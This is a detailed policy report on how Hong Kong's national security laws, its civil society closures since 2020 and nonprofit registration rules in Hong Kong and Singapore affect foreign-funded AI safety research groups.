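Article 43 of the 2020 national security law and its implementing rules let police require certain groups to hand over information without accusing them of a crime. The rules originally covered foreign and Taiwan political organizations and their agents. This power is probably the part of the law that a foreign-funded research group is most likely to encounter.

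The police used this power to demand information from the Hong Kong Alliance, a pro-democracy group, on the ground that it was a foreign agent. A magistrate convicted three of the group's leaders for refusing, but in March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal, the city's highest court, overturned the convictions. It held that prosecutors had to prove the Alliance was in fact a foreign agent, and that they had made a fair trial impossible by redacting the only material they relied on to prove it.

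The government rewrote the rules a year later, and the changes took effect on 23 March 2026. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026) contains the new text and the government's explanation. The rules now refer to "external forces", a term that covers foreign governments, international organizations, political parties outside China, and any other outside organization that "pursues political ends". The term also covers bodies and individuals that any of these control.

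A person or group becomes an agent of an external force by meeting two conditions:

- It has a connection with the external force, which can mean that the force directs, employs, subsidizes or funds it, even indirectly and even outside Hong Kong.
- It carries on an activity that it intends to benefit the external force, or that it knows or ought to know would probably do so.

Before the change, an agent had to act for the foreign body's benefit. The government complained that this test "merely concerns the subjective intent" of the person. Under the new test, a group can be an agent without intending to be one.

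Police can demand information from a group if the police commissioner reasonably believes that the group is an agent and that the demand is necessary for preventing and investigating a national security offence, and if the secretary for security approves. They can ask for the names, addresses and identity document numbers of staff and members in Hong Kong, and for details of the group's activities, assets, income, donors and spending. They can also require regular updates and summon managers to answer questions. A group cannot refuse because it promised confidentiality, so an AI safety group might have to disclose what a donor or a laboratory had told it in private.

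Refusing to provide information can bring a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Giving false information can bring up to three years in prison and a fine of up to HK$500,000. People must answer even if they fear incriminating themselves, but if they object first, prosecutors cannot use the answer against them in most criminal cases. This protection does not cover supporting documents.

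A group that thinks the demand is wrong has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change it. The hearing is normally closed, and the police can give the judge evidence that the group never sees. The judge must refuse to cancel the demand if the commissioner had reasonable grounds for it and still has them. The government reasonably argues that this is fairer than making people break the law before they can challenge the demand. But the procedure also gets around the 2025 judgment, because prosecutors no longer have to prove at trial that the demand was lawful.

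The same amendments let police demand passwords from suspects and from anyone who owns or uses a device they are lawfully searching. This power is less unusual, and Hong Kong's government lists similar ones in Britain, Australia and Singapore. A group would therefore not avoid such powers by choosing Singapore.

### "Management" of foreign NGOs

Article 54 requires Beijing's security office, the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Hong Kong and the city government to "strengthen the management of and services for" foreign NGOs and news agencies in the city. It does not require these groups to register or have a sponsor, and it contains no list of permitted activities and no penalty. Its wording still sounds like the start of a Hong Kong version of the mainland's Overseas NGO Law.

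The instruction is aimed at officials, so a foreign NGO cannot break it, but it could later be the legal basis for stricter rules. Article 9 similarly requires the city government to strengthen supervision of universities and social organizations, which is relevant to a body such as the University of Hong Kong's AI governance hub.

### The 2024 ordinance

Since 1997, the Basic Law had required Hong Kong to pass its own security law. According to Brand Hong Kong (2024), legislators passed that law on 19 March 2024 and it took effect four days later. It has 39 offences, as the South China Morning Post's *As it happened* reported, and some of them apply outside the city. Three parts of the law matter most to a research group.

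Section 52 makes external interference a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person commits it by collaborating with an external force, using improper means, to bring about an "interference effect", such as influencing a policy of the Hong Kong or central government or harming China's relations with a foreign country. Accepting money from an external force for the work is one way of collaborating with it.

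Think tanks try to influence policy, so one with a grant from a foreign government could meet most of this definition through its ordinary work. It would normally still be within the law, because the definition also requires improper means. These include knowingly making a material misrepresentation, threatening violence, causing someone financial loss and committing another crime.

The ordinance defines state secrets broadly, while the 2020 law does not define them. Besides defence and diplomacy, the definition covers secrets about economic and social development and about technology and science, in the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. The information must be secret, and its disclosure without lawful authority must be likely to endanger national security. A company's unpublished test results are not a state secret just because the company wants to keep them private. But they can be one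 even if no official has marked them as secret, and if the question comes up in court, the chief executive can settle it with a binding certificate.

Researchers have a defence to the main offences if they had no reason to think that the material was a state secret. The ordinance also protects some disclosures of serious threats to public safety, if the public interest clearly outweighs secrecy. AI safety researchers would be unwise to plan a project around the public-interest protection.

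Under section 60, the secretary for security can ban a local organization if he reasonably believes this is necessary for national security. He can also ban a political body that has a connection with a political organization abroad. He doesn't need a conviction or a court order, but he normally has to give the organization a chance to respond first. After a ban, it is a crime to run the organization, join it or give it money. A ban is a more serious threat to a small nonprofit than a fine, because it ends the organization and exposes its supporters to prosecution.

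The ordinance also punishes sedition. Since March 2026, customs officers have been able to seize books and other articles at the border if they reasonably suspect a seditious intention. A report arguing that the Communist Party cannot be trusted with advanced AI might count as seditious, though a technical report on AI evaluations should be safe.

### A US grant, a report and a briefing

Suppose a Hong Kong nonprofit with five staff accepts US$300,000 from an American foundation. It spends a year comparing how six mainland AI firms test their models for dangerous capabilities, publishes a report, and sends two researchers to brief foreign government officials.

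Taking the grant looks lawful. The foundation is an organization outside China for the purposes of Article 29, but the money is for research, not for any of the five hostile acts. It is harder to say whether the grant makes the nonprofit an agent under the Article 43 rules, because that depends on whether the foundation "pursues political ends", a phrase the rules don't define.

A foundation that pays only for technical research has a good argument that it does not pursue political ends, which would make it an external force. The argument is much weaker if the foundation also campaigns for AI legislation in Washington. If the foundation is an external force, the nonprofit is probably its agent, since it ought to know that publishing the report will advance the foundation's aims. Being an agent isn't a crime, but the police could then demand the nonprofit's records if they thought this necessary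 for preventing and investigating a security offence. A foreign government's own AI institute would undoubtedly be an external force if it gave the grant.

The research looks lawful as long as the staff use published safety frameworks, papers and company statements. Interviews with employees are riskier. An engineer might mention that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into power-grid software, or that the army is a customer. A government could plausibly call either fact a technological secret whose disclosure would endanger national security, and the researchers would have trouble claiming they had no reason to suspect this. Paying the engineer would increase the legal risk, because Article 29 specifically covers obtaining secrets "with payment" for someone abroad. These risks are hard for AI safety researchers to avoid, because the findings that matter most for safety often have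 military value.

Publishing an accurate report also looks lawful. Criticism of six companies would hardly count as seriously disrupting government policy. If the report recommends stricter rules to Beijing, the nonprofit intends to influence policy, and if the foundation is an external force, the nonprofit is using an external force's money to do so. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that the nonprofit used improper means.

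A deliberate falsehood would count as improper means. Financial loss is less certain, because a company that lost contracts after a bad rating could say that the report caused its loss. A court ought to reject the idea that truthful criticism is improper, but the ordinance has no express exception for research.

The briefing is the riskiest step, and its lawfulness depends on what the researchers say:

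| What happens at the briefing | How it looks under the two laws |
|---|---|
| The researchers present the published findings | Probably lawful: they disclose no secret and request no hostile act |
| They answer questions from unpublished interview notes | Uncertain: the notes might contain state secrets or "intelligence", which the 2020 law leaves undefined |
| They recommend limits on chip exports to the six firms | Dangerous: a court might treat this as a request for sanctions or "other hostile activities" against China |

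The nonprofit could argue that limits on six companies are not sanctions against China, and it might win. But it would have to argue this before designated judges, probably without a jury, and its researchers might be in custody. Holding the briefing in Singapore would not help, because Article 37 applies to a Hong Kong organization wherever it acts. The safest course is to publish everything before the briefing, present only public material, and leave recommendations about export controls to others.

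### Do vague terms deter lawful work?

The Hong Kong government says that groups doing ordinary work have nothing to fear. Article 4 of the 2020 law protects freedom of speech, publication and association. When the government amended the Article 43 rules in March 2026, it told legislators that law-abiding people "will not contravene the law inadvertently" and that organizations could operate normally. It said much the same about the certificates in June, and in October it dismissed British criticism as slander in *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026).

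Officials also argue that other countries have similar laws. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Safeguarding National Security Ordinance* lists foreign statutes that the bureau consulted, including Australia's register of foreign influence and Singapore's penal code. Speaking about the certificates, Secretary for Justice Paul Lam told the public broadcaster RTHK (2026) that many common law jurisdictions defer to the executive on what affects national security.

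Critics reply that people can't obey a rule if they have to guess what it means. Human Rights in China asked what "collusion" means in Article 29. During the debate on the 2024 ordinance, the Hong Kong Bar Association wanted clearer definitions of foreign interference and the theft of state secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *All you need to know about Hong Kong’s domestic national security law*.

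The June 2026 certificates drew sharper criticism. Hong Kong Watch's *New Chief Executive certification powers represent a grave assault* (2026) said they expand executive power by taking power from the courts. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* statement from the same month argued that the authorities now punish increasingly minor acts. Both organizations campaign against the government's policies, but the Bar Association's request is harder to attribute to political motives.

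The government has the stronger argument about plain research. Neither law makes it a crime to study AI safety with foreign money, and most of these groups do nothing close to the hostile acts in Article 29. The government's assurances are weaker for groups that brief foreign officials or handle unpublished information. Phrases such as "other hostile activities" and "political ends" have no clear limits, and the 2020 law offers no way to ask in advance whether a project is allowed. The comparison with other countries also leaves out that a suspect in Hong Kong can face an offence based on an undefined term, a strict bail rule and a certificate that no judge can question, all in the same case.

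Hong Kong's national security laws can deter a group even if it thinks prosecution is unlikely. If the chance is one in a thousand but the penalty is several years in prison, a careful director will stop giving briefings but keep running reading groups. AI Safety Hong Kong tells donors that it does not lobby, which would fit this pattern, though its volunteers may simply not want to lobby.

The government also changed the rules in May 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, each time through subsidiary legislation that took effect at once. EU SEE's *Hong Kong amends National Security Law implementation rules to expand police powers* (2026), an alert from a civil society monitor, criticized the March changes for bypassing the legislature. More changes seem likely. *Hong Kong national security laws must be continually improved, legal expert says* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Wang Zhenmin, a legal scholar and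 former Beijing official, as saying in July 2026 that Hong Kong "cannot put a full stop" to improving its security laws. A nonprofit that took legal advice before accepting a two-year grant would therefore be wise to take it again before publishing the results.

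## What happened to Hong Kong's civil society after 2020

Hong Kong was once one of Asia's leading hubs for nonprofits, and Daily Maverick reported that the city's rule of law had helped attract them. Since the 2020 national security law, around a hundred local groups have closed, several international ones have left, and many of those that stayed have changed how they work. Most of the evidence comes from groups that campaigned on democracy, human rights or labour, so it may not apply to AI safety organizations.

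### Counting the closures

The writer Brian Kern, in *The Decimation of Hong Kong Civil Society*, keeps a running list of Hong Kong groups that closed because of state repression. He includes a group if the authorities forced it to close, or if it announced its own closure and the link to repression was clear. By 5 February 2026 he had at least 107:

| 2019 (from 19 December) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 5 February) |
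|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Kern calls his total a minimum because it leaves out groups that stopped work quietly. The total also depends on his judgement about why each group closed, and he is a firm critic of the government. The largest categories are student organizations, media outlets and labour groups.

In the other main count, *Anatomy of a Crackdown*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Asian Law, Chow, Kellogg and Lai (2024) found that 90 NGOs and 22 media groups closed between 30 June 2020 and the end of 2023. They define an NGO as a voluntary, nonprofit body separate from the state and the market, and they blame the closures on government pressure and the fear it spread. Kern lists 93 closures up to the end of 2023, including media outlets, compared with their 112. The two lists differ on a fair number of groups, but both show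 the main wave of closures in 2021 and the first half of 2022.

Some reports give a much higher figure by adding trade unions. *Enabling Environment Snapshot Hong Kong* (2026), from the Dutch development organization Hivos, mentions 175 disbanded unions in addition to the 90 NGOs. Kern points out that the official register lost 176 unions in 2021 and 2022, but that 144 of them were founded after the 2019 protests began, when people were forming unions very quickly. He thinks many of these closures were political, but lists only 16 labour groups as known cases.

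None of these counts comes with a total for all the nonprofits in the city, so they can't tell anyone what share closed.

The party Demosistō dissolved on 30 June 2020, hours before the national security law took effect. Kern then records no closures until 1 January 2021. That month police arrested dozens of pro-democracy politicians. In June the newspaper Apple Daily closed after the government froze its assets, and dozens of groups closed over the summer. The timing suggests that very few groups closed because of the law's text alone, and that most closed after seeing the police use it.

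Most of the civil society groups that closed did so without any of their members being arrested. Safeguard Defenders' *CCP crushing Hong Kong civil society* found that the authorities had arrested or prosecuted 43 members of ten disbanded groups, when dozens of groups had already closed. Some of the others had received warnings. Su (2022), reporting for AFP, described covert meetings, whispered threats and mysterious phone calls. Such pressure rarely leaves a record, so outsiders often can't tell whether a group made its own decision or was told what to do.

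Departures are less well documented than closures. Kern names eight international organizations that closed or moved their Hong Kong operations, including Amnesty International's regional office and the Asia Monitor Resource Centre, but he offers them as examples rather than a complete list.

### Arrests and convictions

The latest official figures show that by early April 2026 the authorities had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, charged 208 and convicted 180. China's Ministry of State Security published the figures for the sixth anniversary of the national security law, according to the news agency 香港中通社's report *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026).

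Nearly half of the people arrested had not been charged, but most of those charged had already been convicted. Arrests have continued well after the wave of closures. The official total was 332 in June 2025, according to Hivos' *Enabling Environment Snapshot Hong Kong* (2025), and it rose by about six a month over the next ten months. Human Rights Watch says that police increasingly do not announce these arrests, which makes it harder to find out what the suspects had done.

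Collusion with foreign forces accounts for a small part of the total. Chow and colleagues counted 38 people arrested for it by the end of 2023, of whom prosecutors had charged nine, along with three companies. But the penalties can be very heavy. In February 2026 a court sentenced Jimmy Lai, the founder of Apple Daily, to 20 years in prison for conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material.

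### The Hong Kong Alliance: prosecution

For three decades the Hong Kong Alliance in Support of Patriotic Democratic Movements of China organized the city's annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It also called for an end to one-party dictatorship in China. In 2021 prosecutors charged the group and three of its leaders with inciting subversion. Leaders of the group eventually won a separate case over its refusal to give police information.

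When the trial opened in January 2026, the Alliance's leaders had been in custody since September 2021, according to Hivos. Albert Ho pleaded guilty, while Lee Cheuk-yan and Chow Hang-tung fought the charge. Their lawyers argued that the slogan was about moving towards democracy and that the Alliance had never asked anyone to use illegal means, according to an Associated Press story quoted in the blogger biglychee's *Anyone expecting a ‘not guilty’ verdict?* (2026).

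Three judges convicted Lee, Chow and the Alliance itself on 21 August 2026. *2 organizers of Hong Kong's Tiananmen vigils convicted in national security case* (Leung, 2026) reports that the judges held that to "end" one-party dictatorship meant to overthrow the Communist Party's leadership. Because China's constitution makes that leadership an essential feature of the political system, they found that calling for its end breached the constitution, and they treated this breach as one of the "other unlawful means" in the security law.

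On 11 September the court fined the Alliance HK$1.5 million. It sentenced Chow to seven years and three months in prison, Lee to seven years, and Ho to five years and two months, according to *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

The government denied that the court had punished anyone's political views. In a statement reproduced in *Responses to HK Alliance convictions* (biglychee, 2026), it said the defendants had carried on even though they knew they might have gone beyond lawful free expression. The charge covered only July 2020 to September 2021, so it is fair to say that the Alliance was not on trial for its earlier vigils, but the group had made the same demand openly for decades.

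An AI safety group has no reason to call for the end of Communist Party rule, and it would not do anything close to what was done in this case. The judges' reasoning is more worrying. They found that a conflict with the Chinese constitution was enough to count as "unlawful means", even without a call for violence. A foreign-funded group can't be sure how they would interpret the equally open-ended phrases in the article on collusion.

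### Amnesty International and The New York Times: moving work elsewhere

In October 2021 Amnesty International announced that it would close its two Hong Kong offices by the end of the year. One belonged to a local membership section that taught people about human rights. The other was a regional office that did research and campaigning on East and Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Amnesty said it would move the regional work to its other offices in the Asia-Pacific.

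Amnesty said it left because of the national security law. Anjhula Mya Singh Bais, the chair of its board, said the law had made it "effectively impossible" for human rights groups to work freely in the city, and that nobody could know which activities might lead to criminal sanctions. The statement describes a risk to staff but mentions no charges against them. Amnesty left because of what it had seen happen to others, and its offices elsewhere could take over the research.

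Amnesty's local section had a harder time because its work was in Hong Kong. It took until April 2025 to reopen abroad, and Kern says it is the first Amnesty section entirely in exile.

Weeks after the law took effect, the New York Times announced that it would move its digital news operation from Hong Kong to Seoul. It moved because it was having trouble getting work visas for journalists, which had previously been easy to get, according to Safeguard Defenders. An AI safety group that depends on foreign researchers could also have visa problems, even if nobody accused it of a crime, though engineers are a less obvious target than journalists.

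Moving also has drawbacks. A former employee of another international NGO told Chow and colleagues that staff had to choose between a job abroad and severance pay. An activist who left said she could no longer sense what was happening locally. But a former board member of one relocated group said the people it served became more willing to contact it because they thought the risk was lower.

### China Labour Bulletin: a mainland-focused group closes

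China Labour Bulletin used Hong Kong as a base for work on the mainland, much as an AI safety group might. Han Dongfang, a worker who helped lead the 1989 Tiananmen protests, founded it in 1994 to work on mainland labour conditions. It kept a database of strikes and protests there (The Independent, *Hong Kong rights group shuts down after years of advocating for workers*, 2025) and had more than a dozen full-time staff (AsiaNews, 2025).

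China Labour Bulletin said on its website that all its grants came from outside China, from government and quasi-government bodies, trade unions and private foundations. *What happened to China Labour Bulletin?* (Kern, 2025) describes the group as pragmatic enough to cooperate with the mainland's official trade union. Kern knew of no case in which the authorities had called it "anti-China".

On 12 June 2025, China Labour Bulletin announced that it was dissolving. It cited "financial difficulties and debt issues", according to The New York Times' *China Labor Bulletin closes* (2025). Its website went offline the next morning, and readers lost access to the archive. Its founder, Han Dongfang, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the reason was financial and that he planned to stay in Hong Kong, but refused to say much else.

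On the night of the announcement, the Hong Kong government disclosed a joint operation by the city's national security police and Beijing's security office, the first such operation it had publicly acknowledged. The two agencies were investigating six people and one organization for suspected collusion between November 2020 and June 2024. Officers had searched the six people's homes and the organization's office, taken bank documents and devices, and made the six surrender their travel documents. The government didn't name the organization or mention any arrests.

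Many people assumed the organization was China Labour Bulletin. The timing and the foreign grants both fit. Radio Free Asia's *China labor rights group shuts down in latest setback for civil society* (2025) also mentions the two events together but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

The address counts against this theory, because the government said the organization's office was in Kwai Chung, while China Labour Bulletin's advertised office was in Cheung Sha Wan, in the neighbouring district. But a security guard there said the group had moved out a month earlier, and Kern heard talk of a new office that might have been in Kwai Chung. Han's account doesn't settle the question. A May 2025 rule makes it an offence to disclose information about an investigation by Beijing's office without a reasonable excuse, so he probably couldn't have said so if his group was the target.

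The financial explanation might also be true. Radio Free Asia's Cantonese service closed a few weeks later after cuts in American government funding, and a group that depended on foreign grants could have had similar problems. The two explanations are also compatible. The founder of another group told Chow and colleagues that it had closed because it could find no safe way to accept foreign money, which was a financial problem created by the law.

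The cause of China Labour Bulletin's closure remains unconfirmed. For an AI safety group, the case is both encouraging and worrying. China Labour Bulletin used foreign money to collect politically sensitive facts about the mainland for almost five years after the National Security Law took effect, longer than many people would have predicted in 2020. The organization and its archive then disappeared in a day, and its donors and partners never got a full public explanation.

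### What people stopped saying

The best evidence on self-censorship comes from Chow and colleagues' interviews with 27 people from 26 Hong Kong NGOs, including unions, professional groups and research institutions. Most of those whose groups were still open said they had changed how they worked.

Many groups had become more careful about language. One human rights advocate said his group now wrote descriptive reports that set out where the government had failed to comply with a treaty but left out strong criticism. Other groups deleted old social media posts. A former student leader said book and film clubs had cancelled most of their planned meetings.

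Contact with foreign organizations and governments also declined. Groups stopped signing joint statements with organizations abroad, and one veteran activist had refused to meet foreign consulates that reached out. A former employee of an international human rights group said that after July 2020 nobody in Hong Kong would openly organize an event with it.

The study can't show how common self-censorship is among nonprofits in general, because the researchers looked for people whose groups had closed or suffered badly, then found more through personal contacts. They held 17 of the interviews outside Hong Kong. Many of the interviewees had gone into exile, and people who leave probably take a darker view than those who stay. The research ended in 2023. A better sample would be hard to get, though, because people still in the city have good reason not to talk.

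A second study, CECC's *Hong Kong's civil society*, is based on interviews with a broad range of people in the sector. The CECC is a commission of the US Congress, so it is not a neutral party.

Evidence about academics is even thinner. Chow and colleagues say that some legal scholars stopped commenting on the security law, and that academics, NGOs and media outlets now avoid discussing Western sanctions. The second claim is too broad for 27 interviews to support, but it is plausible that these groups discuss sanctions less than they did. That would matter for AI policy work, where export controls on chips are a standard subject and are hard to separate from sanctions.

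### What continued

Many organizations still work in Hong Kong. Kern mentions Oxfam, Greenpeace and the Society for Community Organization, a local service group, and says the groups that remain tend to be those people see as unrelated to politics, law or human rights. Activists told Chow and colleagues in 2023 or earlier that groups still had limited room to work on women's rights, the environment and labour, as long as they kept to the basic needs of the people they served. These groups could publish research and politely submit opinions to the government.

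Civil society groups have since had less room to operate. The League of Social Democrats, which Chow and colleagues cited as an example of a group that had survived, dissolved in June 2025, reportedly under pressure to do so before 1 July. Hong Kong Unison, which had served ethnic minorities for 24 years, closed the same year. It said its mission was complete, but former staff suspected that the political climate had played a part.

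Service charities that take government money must also accept a security condition. Hivos quotes a policy under which the Social Welfare Department may end its funding agreement with an NGO that takes part in activities that break national security law.

Hong Kong's universities have kept operating, but all eight public ones have stopped supporting their student unions financially. Six college unions at the Chinese University of Hong Kong closed between December 2025 and January 2026. Three blamed the university's refusal to recognize them, and another described a long, failed attempt to register with the police. Universities still seem willing to support AI research, judging by the University of Hong Kong's plans for its AI governance hub.

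Foreign companies mostly stayed too. About 1,300 American companies were based in Hong Kong in 2023, according to *The Fall Of Hong Kong* (Kennedy et al., 2024). That figure doesn't show whether the number had fallen, or how freely business chambers speak, but Kern's breakdown of closures by type includes no chambers of commerce. It includes only one technology organization, g0v.hk, which closed in June 2021 and was a civic group that used technology to promote an open society, not a research laboratory.

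### The government's case that stability has returned

Officials see the same six years as a success. On 3 December 2026 a spokesperson for Hong Kong's Security Bureau said public order remained stable and the business environment was good, although there were still some risks to national security. China's Ministry of State Security says the law targets a very small number of people, and notes that Hong Kong ranks third among the world's financial centres. In October the Hong Kong Government said the security laws do not affect normal exchanges between local organizations and other countries.

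Some of this is true. There have been no large demonstrations since 2021, and 394 arrests is a small number in a city of 7.5 million. Kern's figures show closures falling from 66 in 2021 to two in 2024, which fits the claim that the worst of the upheaval is over. But closures rose to eight in 2025, and the low numbers may partly reflect how few opposition groups were left to close.

Contentment alone doesn't explain the lack of protests. Police say they have not rejected a protest application since 2022. But in April 2023 the organizer of a planned Labour Day march went missing for about four hours, then cancelled the march. He said the security law prevented him from explaining why.

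Growth in the number of registered groups would be a useful test of the government's case, but a current official total is hard to find, and it would not distinguish a new sports club from a new policy institute. In August 2025 the government listed around 300 societies for removal from the register. Hivos identifies only six of them as democracy or localist groups, and the rest may have been inactive.

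The claim about normal exchanges is the weakest. It may be right about what the law forbids, but the people Chow and colleagues interviewed had given up foreign partners and stopped meeting diplomats anyway. There had been only 38 arrests for collusion by the end of 2023, so fear was much more widespread than prosecution.

### How far this applies to AI safety

The closures are poor evidence that a technical AI group would have to close. Most of the groups on Kern's list had taken a side in Hong Kong's own political conflict. Even the organizations of actuaries, psychologists and finance workers on the list had formed to support democracy, often after the 2014 protests. Their profession didn't protect them from the trouble their politics caused. A group that studies how to test AI models, and has no position on how Hong Kong should choose its leaders, looks more like an ordinary professional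 society.

The Standard's *Veteran pollster speaks of fears for civil society* reports that former chief executive Carrie Lam said organizations could carry on, but that the government would end its relationship with a professional body that did something political. This is a problem for an AI group because the government decides what counts as political. It could treat research on how mainland companies handle dangerous capabilities as engineering one year and as foreign interference the next, particularly if relations with Washington get worse.

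Foreign-funded policy research about the mainland is closer to what China Labour Bulletin did. But one unconfirmed case is weak evidence, and strikes are a more sensitive subject in China than AI safety, which Beijing officially supports. Kern's other examples of mainland-focused groups that closed, the Alliance and the China Human Rights Lawyers Concern Group, also worked on rights. There is very little evidence either way about independent, foreign-funded groups that study China from Hong Kong and don't work on rights or labour.

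An AI group that falls out of favour with officials can also expect pressure through ordinary rules. The bookshop Book Punch faced a charge under the Education Ordinance for hosting a Spanish class, and another under entertainment rules for a comedy night. Hotels and other venues have cancelled fundraising events for the Hong Kong Journalists Association at short notice. An AI safety group that runs courses and public talks depends on the same permissions and venues. Nothing suggests that officials would use these rules against a group they had no objection to, but the rules could force a small nonprofit to close long before anyone raised national security concerns.

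The risk therefore depends much more on what an organization does than on whether it uses the label "AI safety". Reading groups and technical research look fairly safe on the record so far. Briefing foreign diplomats or discussing export controls looks riskier, because surviving groups gave up that kind of work. AI Safety Hong Kong has run public events without reported trouble, but only for a few months. That is weak evidence of safety, since China Labour Bulletin's quiet period under the same law lasted nearly five years.

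## Registering and running a nonprofit in Singapore and in Hong Kong

Forming a nonprofit company is routine in both Singapore and Hong Kong. Unlike mainland China, neither city requires founders to find a government sponsor first. It is harder to get charity status, hire foreigners, or use foreign money for work that officials consider political. Singapore is strict about this too. In the past decade, its government has refused to register a company because of foreign funding and has expelled a professor who specialized in US-China relations.

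### Directors, secretaries and auditors

Singapore's company regulator is the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which lists its main requirements in *Choosing company directors & other key officers*. Hong Kong's come from its Companies Ordinance and, for charities, from the Inland Revenue Department's *Tax Guide for Charitable Institutions and Trusts of a Public Character* (2023). For a company limited by guarantee, the steps compare as follows:

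| Step | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | At least one, who must live in Singapore | At least two, who can live anywhere |
| Company secretary | A person living in Singapore, within six months | A Hong Kong resident, or a firm with an office there |
| Audit | An auditor within three months, unless the company is exempt | Every year, unless the company is dormant |
| Charity status | Separate registration with the Commissioner of Charities | Recognition by the tax department, which aims to reply within four months |

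The requirement to have a resident director is the main obstacle in Singapore for founders who live elsewhere. A foreigner living there on a work pass might be able to serve, but has to check with the authority that issued the pass. Otherwise the company can pay for a nominee director, a local person who follows someone else's instructions. ACRA warns that nominees have the same legal duties as any other director. A nominee may well resign if the group's China work starts to look controversial, and the company would then need a replacement quickly.

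Small companies in Singapore can skip the audit only if they are private, according to ACRA's *Audit exemptions*. Emerhub, a firm that sells company services, classifies companies limited by guarantee as public. A nonprofit registered as one should therefore expect to pay for an audit, even if it has only two staff and one grant.

Foreign staff need a work visa in both cities. In Singapore, the usual one for professionals is the Employment Pass, which has a minimum salary, so a nonprofit can't use it to bring in a researcher on a token stipend. Concordia AI's preference for hiring citizens and permanent residents avoids this problem. In Hong Kong, an employer normally has to show that it could not easily fill the job locally.

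The company also needs a bank account before it can receive a grant. Banks will probably ask who controls the company and where its money comes from, and a company with founders abroad, a paid nominee and a single American donor will have more to explain than most. No AI safety group seems to have published a description of its experience opening a bank account in either city.

### What two groups planned to spend

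AI Governance Exchange, the two-person project that wanted a neutral base in Singapore, published an itemized budget in 2025. Sun asked donors for about US$5,000 to set up the company:

- US$2,000 for incorporation and legal advice
- US$1,500 for a nominee director
- US$1,000 for a company secretary, bookkeeping and help with the first audit
- US$500 for a virtual office address

The incorporation and legal advice would be a one-off expense, but the other services would cost US$3,000 in total every year for as long as the founders lived abroad. Working in Singapore for one month would have cost another US$7,000, or US$15,000 with stipends for the two founders. They raised US$12,365, enough for the legal set-up and the month in Singapore without stipends.

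The US$1,500 figure for a nominee director may now be too low. Since 9 June 2025, the law summarized in ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024* has required anyone who acts as a nominee director as a business to do so through a registered provider. Providers must also carry out anti-money-laundering checks. Singapore Law Watch's *Nominee directors may seek higher fees under new laws* quotes a lawyer who expected fewer nominees to be available because they must be "fit and proper".

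The volunteers at AI Safety Hong Kong asked for much larger sums, but most of the money was for things other than registration. Their US$20,000 tier includes "basic incorporation" along with a year of monthly events, shared office space, digital tools, outreach and marketing. The US$60,000 tier includes full incorporation as a company limited by guarantee and an application for Section 88 status, Hong Kong's tax exemption for charities. It also includes a team room for 12 months, bigger venues, catering, a research programme and Chinese versions of the group's materials. A further US$25,000 would mostly pay for a conference of about 150 people in 2027.

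These tiers can't be compared with Sun's US$5,000, because each tier's price covers both the legal work and a year of programmes. The volunteers don't explain what "basic incorporation" means. It might mean setting up a company without applying for charity status. Because the volunteers already live in Hong Kong, they save the money that Sun's plan spends on hiring a local representative for the company.

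### Charity status

A group in Hong Kong can register a company, employ people and accept grants without Section 88 status. The status exempts it from profits tax, subject to conditions, and lets local donors deduct their gifts, up to 35 percent of their taxable income, according to the Inland Revenue Department's *Charitable Donations and Tax-Exempt Charities*. The deduction would help a group raise money from bankers in Hong Kong, but not from an American foundation that pays no tax there.

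A charity's purposes must be exclusively charitable. No Hong Kong statute defines "charitable", so the department relies on four categories from an 1891 English judgment: relieving poverty, advancing education, advancing religion, and other purposes that benefit the community. An AI safety group would do best to apply under education, which includes spreading knowledge of an academic subject and can take place anywhere in the world. If it described its purpose as protecting people from dangerous AI, it would probably fall under the general category, where it would have to show that its work benefits the Hong Kong community. That would be harder for a project about laboratories in mainland China.

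Political aims are not charitable, and the department's examples of them include changing the law and reversing government policy. A group founded to win stricter AI regulation would therefore probably not qualify as a charity. AI Safety Hong Kong responds to official consultations, which it could defend as a by-product of research and teaching. But its cheapest tier includes "advocacy outreach", which it would have to describe carefully in an application.

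Directors of a Hong Kong charity normally can't take a salary. This suits AI Safety Hong Kong, whose core team plans to stay unpaid for its first year or so, but it would be awkward for two founders who want to be both board and staff. The Inland Revenue Department allows exceptions for directors with special qualifications that the charity can't otherwise get, as long as they stay out of decisions about their own pay and paid directors make up less than half of a quorum. The official model articles for guarantee companies permit paid directors, so founders who use them will have to amend that provision.

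A charity that sells training or consulting may also owe tax on the profits if it spends a substantial part of them outside Hong Kong. A group that used course fees to pay for workshops in Singapore would need to check whether it owes this tax.

Singapore's Commissioner of Charities normally expects a charity to benefit the local community, wholly or substantially. This might exclude a group that works mostly with Chinese laboratories and Western governments. Sun's budget did not include a charity application, and her company could have operated without charity status.

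### National security in Hong Kong's charity guidance

The Hong Kong government added national security to its tax guide for charities in September 2021, with immediate effect. The South China Morning Post reported that analysts thought the change was aimed at welfare and community groups that leaned towards the opposition.

Hong Kong's Inland Revenue Department warns charities in its 2023 guidance not to engage in or support anything "unlawful or contrary to the interests of national security". It will not regard a charity that does so as genuine. Because of the "or", the warning is broader than the city's security offences: a lawful activity could still be contrary to those interests. The department gives no definition or example.

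Hong Kong tax officials reviewing a charity can consider its past, present and planned activities as well as its stated purposes. They reviewed 3,293 charities in 2024, according to the Inland Revenue Department's *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2025-26*. A group that loses its tax exemption may get a tax bill, which it can challenge before a review board or a court, but it stays registered as a company. Although losing the exemption is much less serious than being prosecuted under the security laws, officials don't have to prove a crime to withdraw it, and the withdrawal might deter donors.

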